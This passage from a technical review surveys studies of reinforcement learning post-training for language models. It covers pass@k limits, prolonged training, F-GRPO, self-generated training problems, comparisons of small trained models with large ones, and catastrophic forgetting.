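The reliability view assumes that the training runs were long and varied enough to produce new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 study from NVIDIA, challenged this assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection that earlier runs may have covered a single subject and stopped before the model began to explore. They add that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

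In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, for about 16,000 processor hours. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

Training took eight consecutive runs because progress repeatedly stalled or reversed. Validation scores fell near the end of the first run. The researchers restored progress by resetting the optimiser and replacing the reference copy in the KL penalty with a recent version of the model. In the third run, the model began to repeat answers without stopping, so they penalised answers that did not end properly in the next two runs. Scores then levelled off again, and rose after the researchers doubled the number of completions per problem to 32 and made two more resets.

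Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. A plateau can therefore come from the training set-up rather than the model's limit. But *Scaling Up RL* does not compare pass@k before and after training, so the gains could still come from greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve. The model often made no meaningful progress on several kinds of puzzle, which Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute to missing skills or knowledge.

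*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also continued training past an apparent plateau. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The check was lenient about format, so better formatting can't easily explain the gain, though greater reliability could.

### Right answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues dispute a different premise, that pass@k measures the ability to solve a problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

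They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. A model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO; neither is a small model. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and another set of easier problems, which the original model could already solve with correct reasoning within a few attempts.

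This objection doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Lucky guesses almost never pass a full set of unit tests, yet Yue and colleagues saw the untrained model catch up in programming too. They also read solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. The untrained model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such GSM8K problems and to five of six AIME problems. The automatic judge in the later study required complete reasoning, so it may have rejected some valid solutions that skipped steps.

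Wen and colleagues found another reason gains can stop early. When they repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly almost every time, but many of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is right, GRPO cannot correct the reasoning using a verifier that checks only answers.

### Problems just beyond the model's reach

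The third disputed premise is that new abilities can appear on ordinary benchmarks. Large models have seen so much mathematics and programming in pretraining that nobody outside the developer can tell which skills are new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which excluded lucky answers.

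GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. The largest reported gain was 42 percent. Gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard.

This explains why tests on familiar problems often show no new ability. On the counting task, for example, the untrained model already solved 98 percent of problems within 64 attempts, so GRPO could hardly raise that figure. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. Their models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on artificial problems, so the size of the gains may not carry over to ordinary small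 models.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) ran a similar test on existing models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 12345 into 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, turning 12345 into 42345. The models first learned each operation separately through SFT. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two in chains of two to four steps. Qu then trained each copy with GRPO and tested it on 150 new chains.

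| Model | Examples of chains | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
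| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations but never produced a correct chain, so GRPO had nothing to reward. Gemma also failed every test problem before GRPO, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

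With 100 examples of chains, GRPO raised pass@64 by 25 to 36 points. By learning from rare successes on some problems, the models became able to solve many others on which all 64 previous attempts had failed. This is new ability by the measure Yue and colleagues used, although no finite number of failures proves that the original chance of success was zero.

After GRPO, pass@64 was usually only slightly higher than pass@1. This means the models solved most problems either nearly every time or not at all, so they would learn little from another round of GRPO.

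A model also needs a suitable strategy to choose. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning through SFT could extend it to somewhat longer problems during reinforcement learning, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60 percent for forward reasoning and 50 percent for backward. A model that had learned both strategies did better because reinforcement learning could select the right one for each kind of problem.

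### How training loses rare solutions

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, explain how GRPO can raise accuracy while making some correct solutions less likely. Let p be the share of a model's completions that are correct and q the share that use a particular rare, correct method. The chance that a group of N completions changes the model without containing the rare method is

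(1 − q)ᴺ − (p − q)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the method is absent. The other two remove groups whose completions are all correct or all wrong, which have no effect in GRPO. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the chance of an update without the rare method is 48 percent for groups of two, 84 percent for groups of eight, 52 percent for groups of 32 and 8 percent for groups of 128. Such an update can make the correct completions in the group more likely and the rare method less likely. Very small groups often have no effect, and very large ones usually include the method. Groups of eight, a common size, often produce an update and often omit the method.

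F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of correct completions)^γ

where γ is usually 0.5. A group with one correct completion out of eight keeps 94 percent of its usual weight, while one with seven correct keeps 35 percent. Training then pushes less on problems that the model already solves often. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
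|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO roughly restored the untrained model's pass@256 while keeping the gain in pass@1. It matched the pass@256 of GRPO with groups of 32, using a quarter as many completions per problem. But just lowering the learning rate recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points, so much of the benefit on these tests may come from smaller updates. On tests outside mathematics, the lower learning rate raised pass@256 only from 55.9 to 57.9 percent, while F-GRPO raised it to 63.3 percent.

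Across three models and three reinforcement learning algorithms, the weighting improved mathematics pass@256 in all nine comparisons, by an average of 3.9 points. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained on logic puzzles with GRPO improved from 74.8 to 79.4 percent on pass@256 and from 40.1 to 41.8 percent on pass@1.

The loss in pass@256 can occur because some problems have become harder for the model to solve at all, not just because it has forgotten alternative methods. Plyusov and colleagues saw the same decline in a maze task that accepted only one solution per problem. Making sampling more random does not fully reverse the loss. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the original model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts.

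### Models with little room to improve

Further training can also worsen a model that is already close to its best on the task. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, used GRPO and LoRA to train five models with at most 1.5 billion parameters each. Each run used one graphics processor for at most 24 hours and cost about $7.20.

High-rank LoRA lowered the MATH-500 scores of two models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its developer had specialised in mathematics, lost only a few points, but Qwen3-0.6B lost many more. At lower ranks, both models' scores mostly stayed the same. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved at the same high rank.

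Khan and colleagues suggest that noisy updates from a short run disrupted skills that earlier training had tuned. The final results were less clear. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the AMC 2023 competition fell from 22.2 to 18.9 percent, but its pass@16 rose from 72.5 to 77.5 percent. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose slightly.

Further training also improved DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, raising its score on AIME 2024 from 28.9 to 40.0 percent. Some of that gain may come from learning to finish within the limit of 3,584 tokens, since the model's answers averaged about 3,150 tokens at the start. A developer can't tell from a model's training history alone whether another round will help, so they need to test each round on held-out problems and keep a copy of the previous model.

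### A model that writes its own problems

Repeated training needs a supply of problems that are still difficult for the model. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B write its own problems. The model read sections of the manual for the programming language Lua and wrote short programs. It then had to predict what each program would print, without writing out any reasoning. The Lua interpreter ran each program to get the correct output.

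Each round had four steps:

1. The current model wrote new programs and predicted the output of each one four times.
2. Programs with at least one wrong prediction joined the training pool.
3. A fresh LoRA adapter, starting from the original model, learned the correct outputs for the whole pool.
4. The new version replaced the current one if it did better on 400 held-out programs.

The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. The interpreter supplied every answer, without a person or larger model, so the model could learn even from programs whose answers it never predicted correctly.

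Schröder ran the three rounds four times with different random seeds. All twelve new versions passed the acceptance test, but this means little because any net improvement was enough to pass. Schröder also selected 889 problems that the original model had failed in all four attempts, and a separate program tested the models on them. The original model got 12 right when tested again. The new versions got 92 to 131 right after one round, 138 to 187 after two and 192 to 241 after three.

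That exam made the first round look better than it was. It contained almost no problems that the original model could solve, so it measured what the model gained from training but could hardly detect what it lost. Schröder therefore created a new exam of 2,340 problems without selecting them by the model's failures. In the table, every result except the untrained model's is an average over four seeds.

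| Training | Programs in the pool | Fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 8.3% |
| one round | 300 | 8.7% |
| two rounds | 900 | 13.8% |
| three rounds | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| single training run on the original model's programs | 900 | 12.4% |
| single training run on the original model's programs | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Accuracy doubled over three rounds, but the first round added almost nothing. After that round, the model solved 3.8 percent of the problems it had previously missed but failed 37.1 percent of the much smaller number it had previously solved, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The second round added 5.0 points (95 percent interval 2.6 to 7.9), and the third added 2.9 (95 percent interval 1.1 to 5.0). Because the first round failed, the procedure did not meet the success criteria that Schröder had set before the fresh exam.

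Most of the total gain came from having more data, since training once on 2,100 programs from the original model achieved three-quarters of it. Training for three rounds finished 2.1 points higher, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6, and the three rounds used 57 percent more training steps. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an improved model writes more useful problems for itself.

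The supply of useful problems can run out. In one earlier attempt, Schröder kept training the same adapter instead of training a new one on a growing pool of problems. The share of new programs the model predicted wrongly fell from 89 percent in the first round to 44 percent in the third, and two of the four repetitions stopped improving. The successful version changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. Another earlier attempt used reinforcement learning on the model's own predictions and added only two to four correct answers on the original exam.

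A related procedure for repairing real software did not clearly help an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on a larger model's verified work, the smaller model solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks, up from 20, a difference that could be chance. Even on the Lua task, the gain was in answers given without written reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the untrained Qwen3-4B got at least 47.3 percent of the fresh exam right, nearly three times the trained model's score without reasoning.

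## Trained small models against large ones

When a small model beats a large one on a narrow task, usually only the small model has been trained on that task. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing between training a small model and paying for a large one. But it is weak evidence about whether size matters, because the large model might have gained just as much from the same training. In the weather study, where the researchers trained both sizes, even the best 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 27-billion-parameter model did before training on the task.

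A fair comparison also gives both models the same tools and number of attempts, and tests them on problems that are new to both. The large model needs a prompt that explains the rules, or it will lose points for mistakes that a little more instruction would have prevented. Of the four comparisons below, only the one on database queries includes a much larger model trained in the same way.

### Circuits: a learned search procedure

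*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to tune analog amplifier circuits. The wiring stays fixed, and the model chooses the transistors' dimensions. At each turn it proposes changes, such as making one transistor 50 percent longer, and a simulator returns the circuit's gain, power use, bandwidth and phase margin (a measure of stability). The model succeeds if it meets the targets for all four measures, within 5 percent, in at most eight turns.

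Training began with SFT on about 6,200 single steps written by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 763-billion-parameter model. Xu, Gao and colleagues then used a version of GRPO that compares eight proposals for the same turn instead of eight whole trajectories. The simulator tries all eight, the model learns from all of them, and one becomes the starting point for the next turn. One variant picks this starting point at random from the valid proposals, and another is more likely to pick higher-scoring ones. Always continuing from the best proposal worked much worse, with 66.5 percent success on familiar circuit types.

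| Model | Familiar circuit types, four turns | Familiar circuit types, eight turns | New circuit types, eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| after SFT | 13.5% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| after GRPO, random choice | 74.9% | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| after GRPO, favouring high scores | 72.5% | 84.3% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.2% | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 67.1% | 90.6% | 86.2% |
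| Bayesian optimisation | 43.4% | 61.6% | 31.8% |

The familiar circuit types are the 35 used in training, with new targets and starting points. The small model beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on them by 48.5 points, but DeepSeek's model was a weak baseline. GPT-6-Astra, which like DeepSeek's model had not been trained on the task, scored 3.5 points higher than the small model on familiar types and 13.6 points higher on the six new ones. The small model beat GPT-6-Astra only on familiar types with a four-turn limit, so part of what it learned was probably specific to those circuits.

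The small model mainly learned how to search. Xu, Gao and colleagues trained another version with the same reward but only one turn per problem, and it reached 47.6 percent on new circuit types, about 23 points below the model trained over eight turns with random choice. After GRPO, the finished model solved more problems in one attempt than the SFT model solved in 32, so GRPO did more than make frequent successes slightly more reliable. Bayesian optimisation, a standard numerical search method, did worse than the trained model when given the same simulation budget.

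Qwen3.5-9B, trained with the same recipe, scored 1.8 points higher than the 4B model on familiar types and 5.5 points higher on new ones. This is the closest thing to a test of size. The choice of starting model mattered far more, since an older Qwen model with roughly twice as many parameters as the 4B model reached only 39.8 percent on familiar types after similar training.

Models that run on another company's servers are also hard to test consistently. Xu, Gao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two halves of the familiar problems at different times, and it scored 35.3 percent on one and 41.9 percent on the other. GPT-6-Astra's scores on the same halves differed by less than a point, so the researchers suspect that DeepSeek's service had changed. The 6.6-point difference is small compared with a lead of 48.5 points, but larger than many of the gaps between training methods.

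A chip designer may be unable to use a large model even if it is somewhat better, because manufacturers often forbid sending their process data to outside services. Testing GPT-6-Astra once on all 1,080 problems cost about $276, or 26 cents per problem. The small model's main GRPO run took about 39 hours on two data-centre processors, and the trained model could then run locally.

### Competition mathematics: strong reasoning, weaker knowledge

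*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model with some of the largest reasoning models available at the time. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model, and fine-tuned it on several verified solutions per problem from strong teacher models. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, giving extra weight to problems the model solved about half the time. Next, they fine-tuned the model on its own verified solutions, and finally they used reinforcement learning to train it to follow instructions.

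| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

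The large models had a better chance here than in the circuit study, because their developers had also trained them heavily on mathematics and programming. But Xu, Liu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so prompts and length limits probably differed. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the top five scores in that column are effectively tied.

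They also report 97.1 percent on AIME 2026 with a more demanding procedure. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out and checks five key claims from each, then takes a vote that favours solutions whose claims pass the check. The large models' scores were obtained without this procedure, so 94.3 percent is the fairer comparison.

Testing on new problems is a better safeguard against leaked answers. On 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, with four attempts at each, VibeThinker-3B passed on 123 of 128 attempts. GPT-5.2 passed on 122, Gemini 3 Flash on 124 and GPT-5.3-Codex on all 128. The scores of VibeThinker-3B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are too close to rank them, but VibeThinker-3B's result on new problems makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for its programming score.

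Based on this pattern, Xu, Liu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning consists of reusable operations, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, which fit into few parameters, while knowledge consists of many separate facts, which take more parameters to store. If so, a small model could match a large one in mathematics but not on GPQA-Diamond, where a question may depend on a fact the model never stored. Their voting procedure raised the AIME 2025 score by 5.3 points but the GPQA-Diamond score by only 2.7, which fits the hypothesis because further reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

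But the science scores do not follow size closely. Qwen3.5-4B, nearly as small, scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 81.9 percent, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. Some of VibeThinker-3B's deficit may therefore come from starting with a programming model and training it mostly on reasoning. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one model on the same data and compare how quickly mathematics and factual recall improve with size.

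### Database queries: both sizes trained

*ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, the smaller E4B with about 4 billion effective parameters and a larger model with 31 billion. Each model turns a question into a database query and can run draft queries, inspect columns and search for stored values before answering. The 1,534 test questions come from 11 databases, none of which appeared in training.

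| Model | Before training | After training | After training, vote over 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.12% | 68.45% | 70.73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.71% | 73.66% | 74.12% |

Training raised the small model's score by 3.33 points and the large model's by 1.95, narrowing the gap between them from 6.6 to 5.2 points. The trained small model still scored 3.3 points below the untrained large one, and even a vote over 16 attempts did not quite make up that difference. The narrowing is uncertain because the paper reports one run of this recipe for each size, and another of its tables lists the large model's starting score as 71.19 percent, which would make that model's gain 2.47 points.

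The small model may have gained more because its attempts varied more. In 16 attempts at a question, it wrote 6.3 different queries on average, compared with 3.4 for the large model. The large model's attempts at a question often all succeeded or all failed, which left GRPO little to learn from.

The larger model learned when and how to use its tools. When Kakkar and colleagues tested it without them, reinforcement learning had improved it by only 0.45 points. Reinforcement learning also barely raised the share of questions the model could solve within 16 attempts, from 76.9 to 77.2 percent. To raise that share, they first fine-tuned the model on verified solutions, including some that it wrote after seeing the reference query for questions it had always failed. Fine-tuning alone raised the share to 81.3 percent, and reinforcement learning afterwards brought single-attempt accuracy to 74.32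 percent. They report this two-stage training only for the larger model.

The test questions come from BIRD, whose reference queries are often wrong. Each query also runs on only one database, so an incorrect query can pass by luck. These problems affect both small and large models, but they make slight differences between models harder to interpret.

### Financial questions: a weak opponent

*How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (Snorkel AI, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-235B on questions about companies' annual reports. To answer one, a model has to find the right tables, query them and calculate a figure such as the ratio of domestic to foreign income. The rLLM team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained the small model with GRPO on about 4,000 questions, with GPT-5-nano judging the answers. Each training run cost less than $500.

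The trained model answered 59.7 percent of the 290 test questions correctly, compared with 51.4 percent for Qwen3-235B. The 8.3-point lead is about two standard errors, so it is unlikely but possible that it is due to chance. Training roughly doubled the small model's score, according to notes on a conference talk about the project (AI Engineer, 2026).

Snorkel AI had an interest in the result because it created the benchmark, collaborated on the training and sells training environments of this kind. But its own leaderboard, in *Building FinQA* (2026), shows that Qwen3-235B was an easy model to beat. GPT-OSS-120B, with half as many parameters, scored 66.6 percent, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 75.9, Kimi K2.5 scored 81.0 and the best models scored about 85.

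Snorkel AI attributes the result to "tool discipline". It says large models invent column names and ignore the rules for queries, while the small model learned to inspect a table before querying it and to retry after an error. This explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward those habits. But Qwen3-235B had no training on these tools, and nobody tested how much the same training or a more detailed prompt would have improved it. The small model may also have benefited from familiarity with the companies, if the 22 in the test were among the 207 in rLLM's dataset.

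Technical failures can also lower a large model's score. On Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*, a related and harder benchmark, attempts that end in a connection error or an endless loop count as wrong. This rule is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know how often the whole system works, but it means the score reflects both the model's ability and the reliability of the software around it.

### Transfer to related problems

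Training on a narrow task often helps with closely related tasks. The 0.8-billion-parameter search agent, for example, trained on one set of questions and improved across seven. In the finance project, a model trained only on questions about a single table scored 66.3 percent on an internal test, compared with 61.6 percent for one trained on a mixture of single-table and multi-table questions. The model may have learned the basic steps more reliably from the simpler questions, although the announcement gives no margin of error.

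In the circuit study, Xu, Gao and colleagues tested transfer in more detail by training on simulated transistors of one manufacturing generation, 65 nanometres, and testing on five others from 22 to 130 nanometres. On new circuit types, success fell only from 72.6 percent to between 61.9 and 71.0 percent. The drop was much larger with a manufacturer's own, more detailed model of 65-nanometre transistors. There, the random-choice variant fell from 86.9 to 55.8 percent on familiar circuit types and from 70.6 to 49.9 percent on new ones. Some targets may have been harder to meet with the more realistic transistors, because the targets came from the simpler simulation.

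Success also fell when the targets were harder. On familiar circuit types, the random-choice variant met 57.9 percent of the harder targets, and training directly on such targets barely changed the result, at 58.0 percent. Xu, Gao and colleagues then changed the reward so that the model had to reach the required gain before it earned credit for easier goals, and success rose to 63.5 percent. Changing the reward therefore helped more here than matching the training problems to the test.

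### Forgetting of other skills

Training on one task can also damage skills that the task does not use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the trained changes are kept in a separate LoRA file, the original model remains available for other requests. Forgetting matters more when one set of weights has to handle all requests, or when the narrow task depends on general skills such as following instructions.

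Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They used dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. With GRPO, scores on the other benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop.

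The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In a small experiment with images of digits, this distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. It accounted for 71 percent in the language models.

A short calculation shows why a model's own answers keep this distance small. Let P be the original model's distribution over answers to a problem, s its pass rate and P_c the distribution of its correct answers alone. For any distribution Q that contains only correct answers,

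KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P_c) + log(1/s)

The first term on the right is zero only if Q equals P_c. Among distributions that are always correct, the closest to the model's current distribution is therefore its own correct answers in their existing proportions. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method with probability 0.20 and by another with probability 0.05. Its own correct answers, mixed four to one, have a divergence of log 4, or 1.39, from its current distribution. A teacher that always uses the second method has a divergence of log 20, or 3.00. The predictor in the experiments is the divergence in the opposite direction, but in the digit experiment the direction used here did almost as well.

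The same reasoning suggests that RFT should cause little forgetting if it keeps sampling from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with a method that trains only on correct answers, sampled from the current model throughout training. The model kept its old skills about as well as it did with GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the text mattered more than whether the model also learned from failures. SFT can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its targets are close enough to the original model, as the digit experiment showed with specially constructed labels.

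Later work supports the ranking but not the idea that reinforcement learning is safe from forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that take both images and text on five tasks in a row, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model can more easily retain a skill it was trained on before the experiment. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is related to GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

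| Training | Each task, just after training on it | All five tasks, at the end | General benchmarks, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO lost less than half as much as SFT on the general benchmarks, but its 6.4-point loss is still substantial. The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Training on five tasks in a row gives a model more opportunity to drift than training on one, and Luo and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal performance on the new tasks.

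They also question whether distance on the new task reliably predicts forgetting. Forgetting depends on how much the model's answers to old problems change, and distance on the new task reflects that change only when the old and new problems are similar. For the same reason, GRPO's usual KL penalty, which is computed only on the current problems, did not consistently reduce forgetting across their three model sizes. CPO instead penalises further changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, which requires no old data.

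*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) theoretically analyses a model with one old and one new behaviour. It finds that SFT on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour, while SFT on data that includes a share of old examples keeps the old behaviour at that share. Reinforcement learning also keeps the old behaviour in this analysis, but *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that its target already includes that behaviour, so the comparison depends partly on the choice of targets.

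Training can also make a model worse at some problems in the subject it is practising, as *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports for Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO. Putting earlier successful trajectories back into the training better preserved the range of problems that models could solve given many attempts.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may harm small models more than large ones. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K's school math problems lowered safety and helpfulness scores as models moved away from their starting point, and that larger models lost less. A developer who trains a small model for direct use by the public should therefore test its safety again after training, even if the task is only arithmetic.
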